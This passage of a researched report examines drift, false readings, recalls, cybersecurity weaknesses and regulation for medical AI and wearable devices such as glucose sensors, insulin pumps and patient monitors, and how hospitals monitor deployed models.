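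The models also use hospital records and scans, not data from wearable sensors. Dropped Bluetooth connections cause missing data too, so wearables may well have a similar problem, but nobody appears to have tested this over time. No published study seems to have kept the model in a marketed wearable or home device fixed for a year or more and tracked its discrimination and calibration against independent diagnoses. The closest studies follow the sensor, its software or the patient.

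### Glucose sensors during wear

Researchers usually summarise a glucose sensor's accuracy as the mean absolute relative difference (MARD), which is the average gap between the sensor's reading and a blood test result, as a percentage of the blood value. A lower MARD means a more accurate sensor.

Average sensor error doesn't seem to grow day by day, as it did in the earlier worked examples. *Accuracy and Reliability of Intermittent Scanning and Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems* tested the FreeStyle Libre 2 and 3 on people with diabetes emergencies and reported a MARD of 13.6% on the first day and 10.4% from day 2 to day 14, with no rise towards the end. *Performance, Safety and Usability of a Third-Generation Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*, a study of children, reported an overall MARD of 8.89% from measurements on days 1 and 2, 8 and 9, and 15 and 16. That pooled figure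 can't show a trend, but a large rise in error in the last days would probably have made it higher.

Glucose sensors age mainly because proteins and scar tissue build up around them and change how fast glucose reaches them, according to *Matrix materials as functional enablers in metabolite sensing*, a 2026 review. Manufacturers build in calibration algorithms to correct for this and limit most sensors to about 10 to 15 days. Sensor error is steady after the first day, which suggests that the correction works for a typical sensor.

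Average accuracy can hide sensors that perform badly. In a 14-day study of 71 adults, *A Prospective Multicenter Assessment of the Accuracy and Safety*, the Yuwell CT3 sensor had an overall mean absolute relative difference (MARD) of 9.1%, but about one sensor in eleven had a MARD above 20%. Sensors that stop working also drop out of the data, so accuracy figures for the final day cover only the sensors that lasted. *Toward standardized continuous glucose monitoring validation* discusses a test in which 36 people wore a Sinocare sensor for 15 days and only 77.1% of the sensors lasted to the end.

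MARD also doesn't show whether errors are high or low. A sensor that always reads 10% high has the same MARD as one that reads 10% high half the time and 10% low the other half, but only the first consistently skews an insulin pump's doses in one direction. In *Prospective Study on Self-Calibrating Continuous Glucose Monitoring Practicality and Accuracy*, which followed hospital patients with COVID-19, the MARD was a respectable 9.9%, but the sensors read 15.5 mg/dL too low on average. In the closed-loop equation used earlier, that error would keep true glucose about 15 mg/dL above target. The study used 253 paired readings from acutely ill people, so the size of the error may differ in healthier users.

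Switching sensor brands can shift the data more than sensor ageing does. *Continuous glucose monitoring using the FreeStyle Libre Pro iQ* compared two similar groups of people who had no antibodies linked to type 1 diabetes. Mean glucose was 11.6 mg/dL higher in the group that wore a Dexcom G6 than in the group that wore the Libre. The groups contained different people, so the sensors may not account for the whole gap. But if a patient switches brands, a forecasting model's input could suddenly shift by about that much, and the shift would persist with later sensors of the new brand.

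Stored readings can also differ from live ones. Diabettech's *It’s ATTD again, and here’s another CGM accuracy study*, a specialist blog post, reports that the Libre 3 smooths its stored five-minute data afterwards and removes outliers. Training a model on those records would give it cleaner data than it receives in use, and this mismatch would exist from the first day, before any sensor had aged.

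### When an update changes the readings

A software update can change a wearable's readings even when the wearer has not changed. *The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement* (Sturrock, Moineddin and colleagues, 2025) used stored records from 253 Canadian adults to compare the seven days before and after each major update to the watch's operating system. As a control, it compared two consecutive weeks before the update.

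| Update | Upgrades studied | Change in exercise minutes | Change in active calories | Change in exercise minutes, control weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| watchOS 5 to 6 | 93 | +1% | −1% | −1% |
| watchOS 6 to 7 | 114 | −8% | −4% | +10% |
| watchOS 7 to 8 | 166 | +13% | 0% | 0% |
| watchOS 8 to 9 | 159 | −9% | −3% | +4% |

The clearest change came with the update from version 7 to 8. Exercise minutes rose by 13% while calories stayed level, so the watch had probably begun to count more of the same movement as exercise. The 8% drop from version 6 to 7 is less convincing, because it followed a 10% rise the week before and returned exercise minutes to about where they started. Replacing the watch made no measurable difference, but the researchers had to pool all hardware changes, which could hide the effect of any one model.

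A 13% change can mislead a system that monitors a patient for behavioural drift. Suppose someone with heart failure exercises for 50 minutes a day, and worsening illness cuts this to 44. If the update arrives in the same week, the watch shows $44 \times 1.13 \approx 50$ minutes, and the decline disappears from the data. Updates also reach most users at around the same time. In this study, 95% of people installed at least one major version, on average within about a month of its release.

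*Assessment of Wrist-Worn Activity Tracker Accuracy for Measuring Sedentary Behavior in Outpatients*, a 2026 study that tested a Fitbit on heart patients, warns that manufacturers often update algorithms without notification, so its results may hold only for the version tested. Another 2026 study, *Harnessing AI for Hypothyroidism Monitoring Using Wearable-Derived Heart Rate Data*, combined five studies that used several Fitbit models and software versions, on the basis that all of them shared the same core sensors and algorithms. That may be reasonable for heart rate, which Sturrock and colleagues didn't test, but the assumption is worth checking.

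### When the patient changes

Treatment can change a patient's data faster than a sensor ages. *Outcomes of Diabetes Management with Continuous Glucose Monitoring Technology*, a 2026 review, describes a study of people who switched from daily injections to the MiniMed 780G automated pump. Their time in the target glucose range rose by 29.7 percentage points, and their HbA1c, which reflects average blood glucose over about three months, fell from 9.1% to 7.3% within six months.

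A forecasting model trained on such a patient's injection records would be subject to both input drift and concept drift. The input drift would occur because high readings would become rarer. The concept drift would occur because glucose would tend to fall sooner after a reading of 200 mg/dL, now that the pump responds to it.

The shift differs between patients. *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* followed 193 people for a median of 231 days after they started on an automated pump. HbA1c fell by 7 mmol/mol among those who began at 58 or above and rose by 1 among those who began lower, so one correction applied to all users would suit neither group. Both studies measured patients' glucose control, and neither tested whether a model's forecasts stayed accurate.

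Illness has similar effects. Thyroid disease, for example, alters heart rate. The Fitbit thyroid study uses this change as a signal, but the same change is drift for a model that estimates fitness or recovery after surgery.

Evidence on seasonal drift is much weaker. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), a hospital informatics specialist says their team's predictions always drift, with the seasons and even between Monday and Friday. The specialist gave no figures and was describing hospital models. Nobody appears to have measured how much seasonal changes in sleep, activity or diet degrade a wearable's model.

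### Alarms that change the outcome

An alarm that works changes the data used to judge it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When staff respond to its alarm with fluids and drugs and the pressure never falls, the alarm looks false in the record.

Retraining on that record can undo the benefit. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of deteriorating, and a ward treats everyone above 30%. Treatment halves the risk, so 20 patients deteriorate instead of 40. A model retrained on these results would estimate the risk for such patients at 20%. The ward would then leave the next 100 untreated, and 40 of them would deteriorate. Retraining on those results would bring the estimate back to 40%. *When Predictions Shape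 Reality* (2026) describes the same danger for models that predict hospital readmission.

Feedback can also make a bad prediction look right. In an illustration by Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives stem-cell transplant recipients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers a machine that oxygenates the blood only to patients above 10%, so these patients go without it and die. Retrained on these deaths, the model puts their chance at 0%.

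Home devices can have the same problem. If a glucose app predicts a low in 20 minutes and the patient drinks juice, the low never happens. An app that learned from its users would count its forecast of 60 mg/dL as an error when the reading came in at 90, and would gradually warn less often, unless the patient had logged the juice.

Feedback may also explain part of what Kopanitsa measured. An effective alarm lowers observed risk mostly among patients with high predicted risk, which by itself pushes the calibration slope below 1. The slope fell furthest in the deterioration and sepsis models, which prompted staff to act, and much less in the diagnostic model, which didn't interrupt anyone. Kopanitsa acknowledges label feedback but didn't model it, so the figures don't distinguish a failing model from a successful one. The paper also cites Day and colleagues (2026), who report a real case in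 which an algorithm became harder to retrain because it worked in the clinic.

One remedy is to compare units or hospitals that have the alarm with those that don't. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest assigning them at random, but note that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a quicker yes-or-no test of whether predictions are changing outcomes, which requires intervening on a limited number of cases. A system in continuous use would need repeated tests.

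The definition of an outcome can also change. In 2016, new international guidelines redefined sepsis around organ failure, so the same patient data could lead to a different diagnosis. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* reports that models built on the old definition perform erratically when researchers judge them by the new one.

### Who watches for drift

Hospitals could detect much of this with existing monitoring tools, but someone has to be responsible for using them. Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, most of them American and about half specialists in clinical informatics. Nearly all knew that models degrade, but none described a well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining them. Most of the failures they recalled had been discovered by chance.

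One had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. The system wasn't an AI model, but it produced the kind of data that models use. The error was found only because a researcher thought the numbers made no sense. At another large centre, the chief informatics officer said that the hospital had monitored nothing five years earlier and had then settled on checking once a year. With yearly checks, a decline like that of Kopanitsa's deterioration model could go unnoticed for months.

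Each group gave reasons why overseeing models in the clinic was someone else's job. A machine-learning researcher said it wasn't a researcher's role and that hospital IT teams were already overwhelmed by old software. Clinicians see individual patients, so one nurse may notice that a tool fails for one kind of patient, and another may notice the same thing months later, without either learning that it is a pattern. Junior engineers who understand a model often leave for better pay. Owens and colleagues add that hospitals have an incentive not to look for failures, because a hospital that doesn't look is harder to hold liable for them.

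Career incentives have the same effect. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that universities reward new models and should treat retraining as scholarship too. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, a separate interview study, ten participants weren't monitoring their AI, mainly because many of their projects were still at an early stage of validation. That is a more defensible reason, and it suggests that some hospitals haven't yet reached the point where drift would show.

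The 21 interviews can't show how common neglect is, because the sample was small, the researchers found participants partly through personal contacts, and people may play down failures at their own institutions. It is still telling that people who work on this problem, many at large academic centres, couldn't name one good system.

Several interviewees wanted to borrow from other fields. American hospital laboratories must appoint a director responsible for checking that each test works locally, even if the FDA has already authorised it, and inspectors visit to confirm this. One interviewee was promoting the same arrangement for AI. It would be harder to apply at home, where only the patient sees the sensor, the phone and the dosing app working together.

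## Recalls, adverse-event reports and the rules behind them

The hospital experts whom Owens and colleagues interviewed recalled finding most failures by chance. Failures that are noticed may be reported to a regulator. In the United States, such reports go into a public FDA database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, and any malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. Patients and clinicians can report voluntarily.

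### Four counts of one database

Researchers have searched MAUDE for reports on machine-learning-enabled devices at least four times. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943, and Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460. Two other teams found 266 and 489.

| Reports | Period | Devices searched | Share coded as injuries |
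|---|---|---|---|
| 266 | January 2015 to October 2021 | 508, of which 25 had reports and confirmed machine learning | 9.4% |
| 489 | Devices cleared from 1995 to July 2023 | 691, of which 36 had reports | 6.1% |
| 943 | 2010 to 2023 | 823 | 8.9% |
| Over 1,460 | 2015 to 2024 | Machine-learning-enabled devices authorised by the FDA | About 7.8% |

The totals differ partly because the teams disagreed about which devices use machine learning. The team that found 266 reports dropped every device whose approval documents and marketing material didn't mention machine learning. That excluded blood glucose meters, which only supply data to other software. Babic and colleagues included DarioHealth's glucose monitor, which accounts for 275 of their 943 reports.

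How reports are matched to devices probably matters as much. The counts of 489 and 943 reports come from similar sets of devices, and a few months of new products can hardly explain almost twice as many reports. Few reports include the device's authorisation number, so searching by number and searching by product name give different results.

The team that analyzed 266 reports found actual harm in 16% of them, about twice the injury share in the larger counts. They read the narratives instead of relying on the injury code, and they counted the extra X-ray dose from a repeated scan as harm, which accounted for 23 of their 43 harmful events. Under the database's injury code, their injury share is close to that in the larger counts.

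When Mitra and colleagues discuss false data injection, they cite a finding from the same 266 reports that over 80% of events (218) involved problems with acquiring data. In 203 of those 218 events, the device captured no data, mostly because a machine broke, froze or moved by itself. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. The device captured wrong data in only 15 events, under 6% of the total. The 80% figure is therefore poor evidence that false readings are common.

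Mistakes in using a device caused only 18 of the 266 events, but 10 of those 18 harmed someone, compared with 33 of the 248 device faults. Five people received a "normal" rhythm result from a consumer ECG during a heart attack. The model may have been right about the rhythm each time, but the product isn't designed to detect heart attacks, and one of the five put off seeking help.

A few of the cases Mitra and colleagues list are closer to the false inputs that researchers simulate. In 2019, a heart monitor missed an arrhythmia because of a Bluetooth fault. DarioHealth recalled 126,271 units of a version of its phone app because the app could log one glucose reading twice. For a program that learns from the log, an accidental duplicate is false data.

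The team that found 489 reports also found that manufacturers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices a total of 113 times. About three quarters of those recalls were for software. One device accounted for 27 of them. Fourteen of the 36 devices with adverse-event reports had been recalled, compared with 26 of the other 655.

### Why the counts give no rate

The number of reports depends on how often people use a device and how often they report its faults:

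$$\text{reports} = \text{uses} \times P(\text{fault per use}) \times P(\text{report} \mid \text{fault})$$

MAUDE holds the reports of a device's errors, but not how often the device was used or what share of its errors were reported. Suppose one ECG app analyses 10 million recordings and gets 100 dangerously wrong, and its users report a tenth of those errors. Another analyses 100,000 recordings and gets 10 dangerously wrong, and its users report them all. Each app has 10 reports, but the second is ten times as likely to get any one recording dangerously wrong.

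Babic and colleagues add that a product may have many reports simply because its manufacturer is conscientious about reporting. They found only two reports on a platform that sends patients' heart-rate alarms to clinicians, and in both cases an emergency alert did not reach its recipient.

The reports are also concentrated on a few products. The four largest product categories in Babic and colleagues' table account for 776 of the 943 reports (82%), which doesn't support their statement that fewer than five devices make up more than 98% of the total. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounts for 319. Any percentage calculated across the whole set therefore mostly describes that system and one glucose monitor.

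The reports are often incomplete or misleading. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, and nearly a third lack its date. Location matters because a machine-learning model may work well in one hospital and badly in another. Both reports coded as deaths describe deaths that were unrelated to the glucose monitor, according to the family or the report itself. Another report records an injury from a false negative heart scan, but the manufacturer later attributed the false negative to an analyst's mistake.

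### False low readings from FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors

On 24 November 2025, Abbott warned users of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose monitors that some sensors could give falsely low readings. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* warns that a person who relies on false lows for a long time may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. Abbott linked the problem to one production line. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and the company estimated that about half of these had expired or been used.

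Abbott's notice listed 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, all outside the United States. By 7 January 2026 the company had reported 860 serious injuries and still seven deaths. On 4 February the FDA classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category. *FreeStyle Libre 3 Recall* (Singh, 2026) gave the same totals on 24 April and added that complaints had come from India.

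These events are associated with the fault, but the fault did not necessarily cause each one. The rise of 124 in about six weeks may not mean that more people were getting hurt, because a recall prompts people to report events from months earlier. If users wore all 1.5 million American sensors in the "expired or used" half, there was one reported severe event for every 26,000 sensors. The true rate is probably higher, since some of those sensors expired in their boxes and some injuries went unreported.

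The official count may have missed at least one death. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, summarises an NBC News report on the death of Michael Ford, an American. Eight days before Abbott's warning, Ford's son gave him fast-acting carbohydrates because his sensor showed low glucose. Ford's sensor came from a recalled production lot, but its serial number wasn't on Abbott's list, and the company doesn't include his death in its total. The son has sued, and a court has yet to test his claim that the reading was "catastrophically inaccurate".

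The Libre cases show that a sensor that reads too low can be more harmful than the closed-loop equation used earlier suggests. A person who sees an alarmingly low reading eats sugar and holds back insulin, and may do so again if the display stays low. Larger errors also matter more. A pump that receives a reading of 50 when the true value is 250 will probably suspend insulin for as long as the error lasts.

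Libre 3 Plus sensors send readings to an automated pump, the Twiist system, according to Mitra and colleagues. The FDA's total doesn't separate people who used such a pump from people who dosed by hand, so the recall can't show whether automation reduced or increased the harm.

The fault came from the factory, so it was neither tampering nor drift through ageing. The accuracy studies described earlier, in which Libre sensors performed steadily for two weeks, tested only the batches they received and couldn't detect faults in others. Abbott told users to check with a finger-prick meter when a reading didn't match their symptoms, a safeguard that also works against drift and tampering. But the sensors are sold to replace that test for most treatment decisions, so many users had little reason to do it.

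### Insulin pumps open to strangers

In June 2019, Medtronic recalled its MiniMed 508 and Paradigm insulin pumps. The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* warned that an unauthorised person nearby could connect to a pump by radio and change its settings, making it deliver too much insulin or stop delivering it. The American Hospital Association (2019) reported that an estimated 4,000 American patients were using the pumps.

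Medtronic couldn't fix the problem with a software update, HIT Consultant reported at the time, so it offered patients other pumps. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT723K Insulin Pump* (2020) lists device design as the cause. It also shows that Medtronic wrote to customers again in January 2023 and that the recall was still open when the agency last updated the record.

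That record covers only ten pumps, because the FDA files each model separately. Mitra and colleagues found another record, with the same kind of weakness, that covers more than 64,000 pumps. The figure of 4,000 probably counts people still using the pumps in 2019, while the 64,000 probably counts pumps distributed over the years. Anyone who adds up recall records to measure exposure will run into this problem.

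In September 2022, Medtronic issued a second warning, this time about a weakness in how its newer MiniMed 600 series pumps communicate with other parts of the system. Medical Xpress (2022) explains that an intruder would have to be nearby while the patient was pairing the pump with another component. Medtronic advised users to turn off remote dosing. The FDA recorded the cause as "component change control", meaning how the company managed a change to a component, which shows that an update can introduce a security weakness as well as remove one.

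Both recalls concern an intruder who could control the pump directly. Such an intruder could give the patient the wrong dose even if the glucose readings were accurate and the dosing algorithm correct. A check on the model's inputs wouldn't detect this.

### A patient monitor with hidden functions

The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that displays temperature, heartbeat and blood pressure. Resellers also market it under other names, such as Epsimed MN-120. On 30 January 2025, the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that its software contains a backdoor. Here, "backdoor" means a hidden function that lets someone bypass the device's security, not a trigger planted in a learned model. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) reports the backdoor in every software version the agency analysed.

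The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) describes three problems. An outsider could take control of the monitor and corrupt its data. A backdoor could compromise the monitor or the network it had joined. Once connected to the internet, the monitor sent patients' personal data outside the hospital or home. An attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a network at the same time, which is the main difference from the insulin pumps.

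The FDA told staff to disconnect the Contec monitors from networks and to look for vital signs that didn't match the patient's physical state. An intruder can't alter that physical state, but staff can only make the comparison at the bedside. Contec's patch, which the FDA announced on 2 July 2025, removes the monitor's networking, so hospitals that install it can no longer watch patients from a central station.

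### The record on deliberate harm

These official records contain no confirmed case of someone harming a patient by altering a medical reading. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the FDA knew of no confirmed harm from the 2019 pump weakness. Nobody had reported an intrusion into the 600 series by September 2022, and the FDA was aware of no cybersecurity incident, injury or death related to the Contec monitors. Each statement covers one product on one date, so none of them can be applied to connected devices in general as of December 2026.

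An agency can only be aware of an attack that someone has recognised. For a false glucose reading, the patient has to notice the error, somebody has to suspect tampering instead of a bad sensor, and an engineer has to examine the device before anyone throws it away. Suppose a fifth of victims notice, and a tenth of those cases get a proper investigation that finds the cause. Each attack then has a 2% chance of confirmation, and the probability that none of $n$ attacks is confirmed is

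$$0.98^n$$

With 34 attacks, this is still about 50%. The percentages are invented, but they show that an empty record is much stronger evidence against many attacks than against a few.

Some reports in MAUDE could describe tampering that nobody recognised. Mitra and colleagues' tally of device problems includes 73 instances of "high readings" and seven of "low readings". These entries describe a symptom rather than its cause, and the most likely explanations are faulty sensors, old test strips and user error. Babic and colleagues give the example of a Dario user who had used an expired strip cartridge. There is no evidence that an attacker caused any of these readings.

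Attacks on healthcare organisations, by contrast, are common. Help Net Security's *Medical devices patients rely on most are least prepared for quantum attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Forescout counted 461 public claims of ransomware attacks on healthcare providers and 300 claims of attacks on them by politically motivated hackers from January to August 2026. Attackers have reason to exaggerate such claims, victims have reason to hide attacks, and Forescout sells protection against them. Even if every claim is true, the count is evidence of extortion and disruption and is not evidence that any readings were altered.

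Device makers suffer such attacks too. In 2026, one disrupted Boston Scientific's order processing and shipping, and staff at its factory in Cork, Ireland, were sent home. Global Security Mag's *Cyberattack disrupts Boston Scientific's global operations and customer shipments* quotes a security consultant who thinks late shipments could lead to cancelled operations. The consultant also says that such a company may have to show that its production and quality records are intact before it ships an implant, which is closer to the problem of false data. The quoted experts work for security firms and had few details of the attack, so this is only a plausible worry.

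Ransomware can harm patients by delaying treatment or taking monitors offline, but staff know that a blank screen is a failure. They get no such warning from a believable false reading, so a hospital's experience of outages is a poor guide to how it would cope with false readings.

### What American law requires against tampering

The FDA's authority depends on what a product is for. AI intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is a medical device (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The agency doesn't usually regulate scheduling software or general wellness information. A step counter and a heart monitor can therefore fall under very different rules even if they use similar sensors.

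Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new applications since March 2023. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. The applicant must:

- submit a plan to find and deal with security weaknesses after the device is on sale, including a way for outsiders to disclose them;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and its related systems are secure;
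- provide patches on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- supply a list of the device's software components.

The FDA revised its guidance on these duties in June 2025 and again in 2026, when it brought the text into line with a new rule on manufacturers' quality systems. In the 2025 version, the FDA interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly, so a Bluetooth link may be enough to bring a glucose sensor that communicates only with a phone under the law. In the guidance, the FDA also asks makers to analyse threats to the whole system, including the other devices and networks it relies on. Elnawawy and colleagues found that most assessments neglected this part of security.

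Section 524B applies when a manufacturer files an application. A pump that the FDA authorised in 2015 comes under it only if its maker later seeks clearance for a change. Hospitals keep equipment for years, and Forescout's data suggest that old devices are slow to gain newer security features. On the hospital networks it examined, 6% of connected medical devices used remote-access software that can support encryption designed to resist quantum computers, compared with 50% of ordinary IT equipment. Updating the rest may require a new software release, recertification or new hardware.

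The law also can't fix the weakness that the incubator test exposed, which lies ahead of the sensor's processor. Patching the wireless link won't remove it, so the maker has to find it in its threat analysis.

### Drift and updates under the FDA

The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. According to Mitra and colleagues, it lists data poisoning, model evasion and performance drift caused by adversaries among the security threats. It also treats drift as an ordinary maintenance problem. The law review article *From Bench to Bedside* quotes its advice that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". Guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, and a draft carries even less weight, so this is a recommendation, but the law requires manufacturers to report injuries and malfunctions.

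A manufacturer that finds drift may want to retrain its model, but a significant change normally needs a new application to the FDA. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing adaptive medical AI, traces this policy from a discussion paper in 2019 to guidance in August 2025.

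Suppose a company sells a patch that detects atrial fibrillation. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model every six months on new recordings, as long as sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above 95%. The company could then release an improved model in weeks. It would need a new application to make the patch detect heart attacks as well, because the plan doesn't cover that.

The fixed test set protects against retraining that makes the model worse overall, but less so against a backdoor, which barely affects results on clean records. A plan that specifies where new training data may come from and who can edit them would address that risk more directly than a higher performance threshold.

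Plans of this kind are optional, and most marketed devices remain locked. *AEGIS* also notes that drift that gradually degrades a model isn't a reportable event in MAUDE. Babic and colleagues explain why with an example. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device hasn't necessarily malfunctioned, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, even though no single case would justify a report.

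The deterioration model that Kopanitsa followed had this sort of problem, and no nurse could have identified any single prediction as a malfunction. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report substantial changes in training data or conditions of use to the FDA every quarter. These reports would cover input drift and concept drift that a manufacturer knows about, but not drift that nobody has measured.

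### European rules and their dates

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art in information security and to protect devices against unauthorised access. Manufacturers can keep selling many older devices under their previous certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class, if they meet certain conditions.

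Article 83 requires every manufacturer to run a system that monitors a device throughout its life and prompts corrective action. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes how this could work for software that screens photographs of the retina. The manufacturer, rather than an outside auditor, would collect the images that clinics submit and periodically compare them with the images from its clinical validation. This makes the scheme practical but leaves the company to evaluate its own product. The comparison would detect a new type of camera but could miss concept drift, because it doesn't use patients' outcomes.

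European law handles the reporting of gradual decline better than American law. The EU Medical Device Regulation counts a deterioration in a device's performance as an incident. Manufacturers must report serious incidents individually, and Article 88 also requires them to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. A sepsis model that missed 20 cases per 1,000 patients in its first year and 35 in its second could fall under this rule. However, the manufacturer would need to collect outcomes from hospitals to detect the rise, and it chooses the statistical method and observation period itself.

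The EU's AI Act adds duties for makers of AI devices that need assessment by an outside body. Article 15 requires them to take appropriate measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future inputs. Changes that the maker set out in advance don't require a new assessment, much as under an American change control plan.

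As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. Device makers do not have to comply yet under either date. For medical devices, the Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, so injuries caused by a bad prediction are still reported under the device regulation.

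A third law, the NIS2 directive, requires important organisations, including healthcare providers and makers of medical devices, to manage cyber risk and to warn national authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Cyber Security 360's *Quando il rischio cyber diventa rischio clinico* points out that compromised medical equipment can produce unreliable data as well as interrupt a service. A hospital that detected false readings on its monitors might therefore have to report them to two authorities under two laws.

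Regulators are trying to agree on common ideas. In April 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published a draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life cycle. The draft is explicitly not a sign that national laws are converging, and each country decides which parts to adopt.

### What stays unreported

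Faults in sensors that feed a model are easy to miss, because a glucose sensor need not use machine learning itself and counts of reports on machine-learning-enabled devices will usually leave it out. The Libre 3 recall came after all four counts had ended. If it had come earlier, the rules of the count that found 266 reports would have excluded it, even if a learned model had used the false readings to recommend a dose.

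Adverse-event reports don't show when staff have stopped trusting a model. Babic and colleagues describe an emergency department where doctors find a triage tool unhelpful and ignore it. No patient is injured and nothing has malfunctioned, so nobody has a reason to file a report, and the manufacturer may never learn that its product doesn't work there.

The reports are sparsest for devices used at home. Hospitals have staff whose job includes reporting, but a patient whose app gives an odd forecast can do a finger-prick test and ignore the forecast without telling anyone. When DarioHealth tried to follow up reports of wrong readings from its glucose monitor, one user refused to help with troubleshooting and another never replied. Without a meter to test, the company could not find out why the readings were wrong.

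## Tests of defences against drift and false data

A good defence catches wrong readings before anyone acts on them, or limits the harm if nobody notices. Only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring them in use, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

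### Inputs that stop or go stale

The simplest check is whether data are arriving at all. Radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, run 17 of their own algorithms on medical scans, more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how a weekly email of run counts revealed that two algorithms had stopped. In one case, somebody had changed the text description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. In the other, a change to the computer systems had stopped the scans from arriving. Before formal monitoring began in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves.

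Partial failures took longer to understand. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often during 2024. Staff reported the failures one by one, and each looked different. The annual review showed that most came from new CT scanners, on scans with very large images or very thin slices. The team stopped sending those scans to the algorithm and started work on a new algorithm. The failures mattered because specialists took a median of 44 minutes to prepare the outline without the algorithm and 19 with it.

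A model that keeps running on old data is harder to notice. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, logged every prediction of a model that warns of organ failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, collecting 223,840 records from 212 patients over 114 days. As the time since the last laboratory test rose from under 2 hours to over 22, the average predicted risk of circulatory failure fell from 0.18 to 0.01. The predicted risk fell even in patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. The model had apparently learned that doctors order fewer tests when they aren't worried.

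The developers checked for this bias before launch and found only a minor effect, but they had excluded moments when key measurements were missing, which is when the bias appears. Counting runs wouldn't reveal it either. Software could record the age of each input and withhold the risk score when a key input is too old. This would also help with the late data that accompanied lost calibration in Kopanitsa's study.

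### Outputs that shift

A hospital can monitor a model's predictions while it waits for the true outcomes. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried this at two British National Health Service trusts. They simulated routine use by running stored chest X-rays, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other, through two companies' AI products. The X-rays stayed at their own hospitals, and only summary figures reached a shared dashboard, on average 20 seconds after an image arrived.

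The output check is a form of the CUSUM detector described earlier. A regression first estimates the probability $p$ that the AI will report a given finding in a patient of that age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, each X-ray adds to a running total:

$$W = \begin{cases} \log\dfrac{2}{1+p} & \text{if the AI reports the finding} \\[2mm] \log\dfrac{1}{1+p} & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

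With $p = 0.1$, an X-ray with a reported finding adds 0.60 to the total and an X-ray without one subtracts 0.10. One finding in ten X-rays lowers the total by about 0.26, and two in ten raise it by 0.43. The monitoring software signals when the total crosses a limit, which Luis and colleagues set so that a stable product would cross it about 5% of the time.

Most findings stayed stable. Three signals appeared for one product and one for the other, although neither company had updated its software. Some of these signals may be due to chance, because the researchers ran a separate chart for each finding and direction. Forty charts with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two false signals on average. The researchers did not introduce any known drift, so the study shows that the monitoring can run in a hospital but not how reliably it detects a real change.

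Their input check flagged 78 of the 898 images as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or image artefacts. Finding these is useful, but the share flagged is a poor measure of the state of the data, because the researchers based the threshold on the 90th percentile of the images' own scores. Roughly one image in ten would exceed such a threshold in any collection.

FAMOS also tracked whether the people reading the X-rays accepted the AI's output. Each trust had four readers, who reviewed 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions. Agreement didn't change at the first trust, but at the second the fitted trend rose from about 70% to 83%. No single reader crossed the limit for a confirmed change. Readers at the second trust may have learned when to trust the product, or they may have stopped checking it. The study didn't have the true diagnoses, so it can't distinguish the two. Several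 of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

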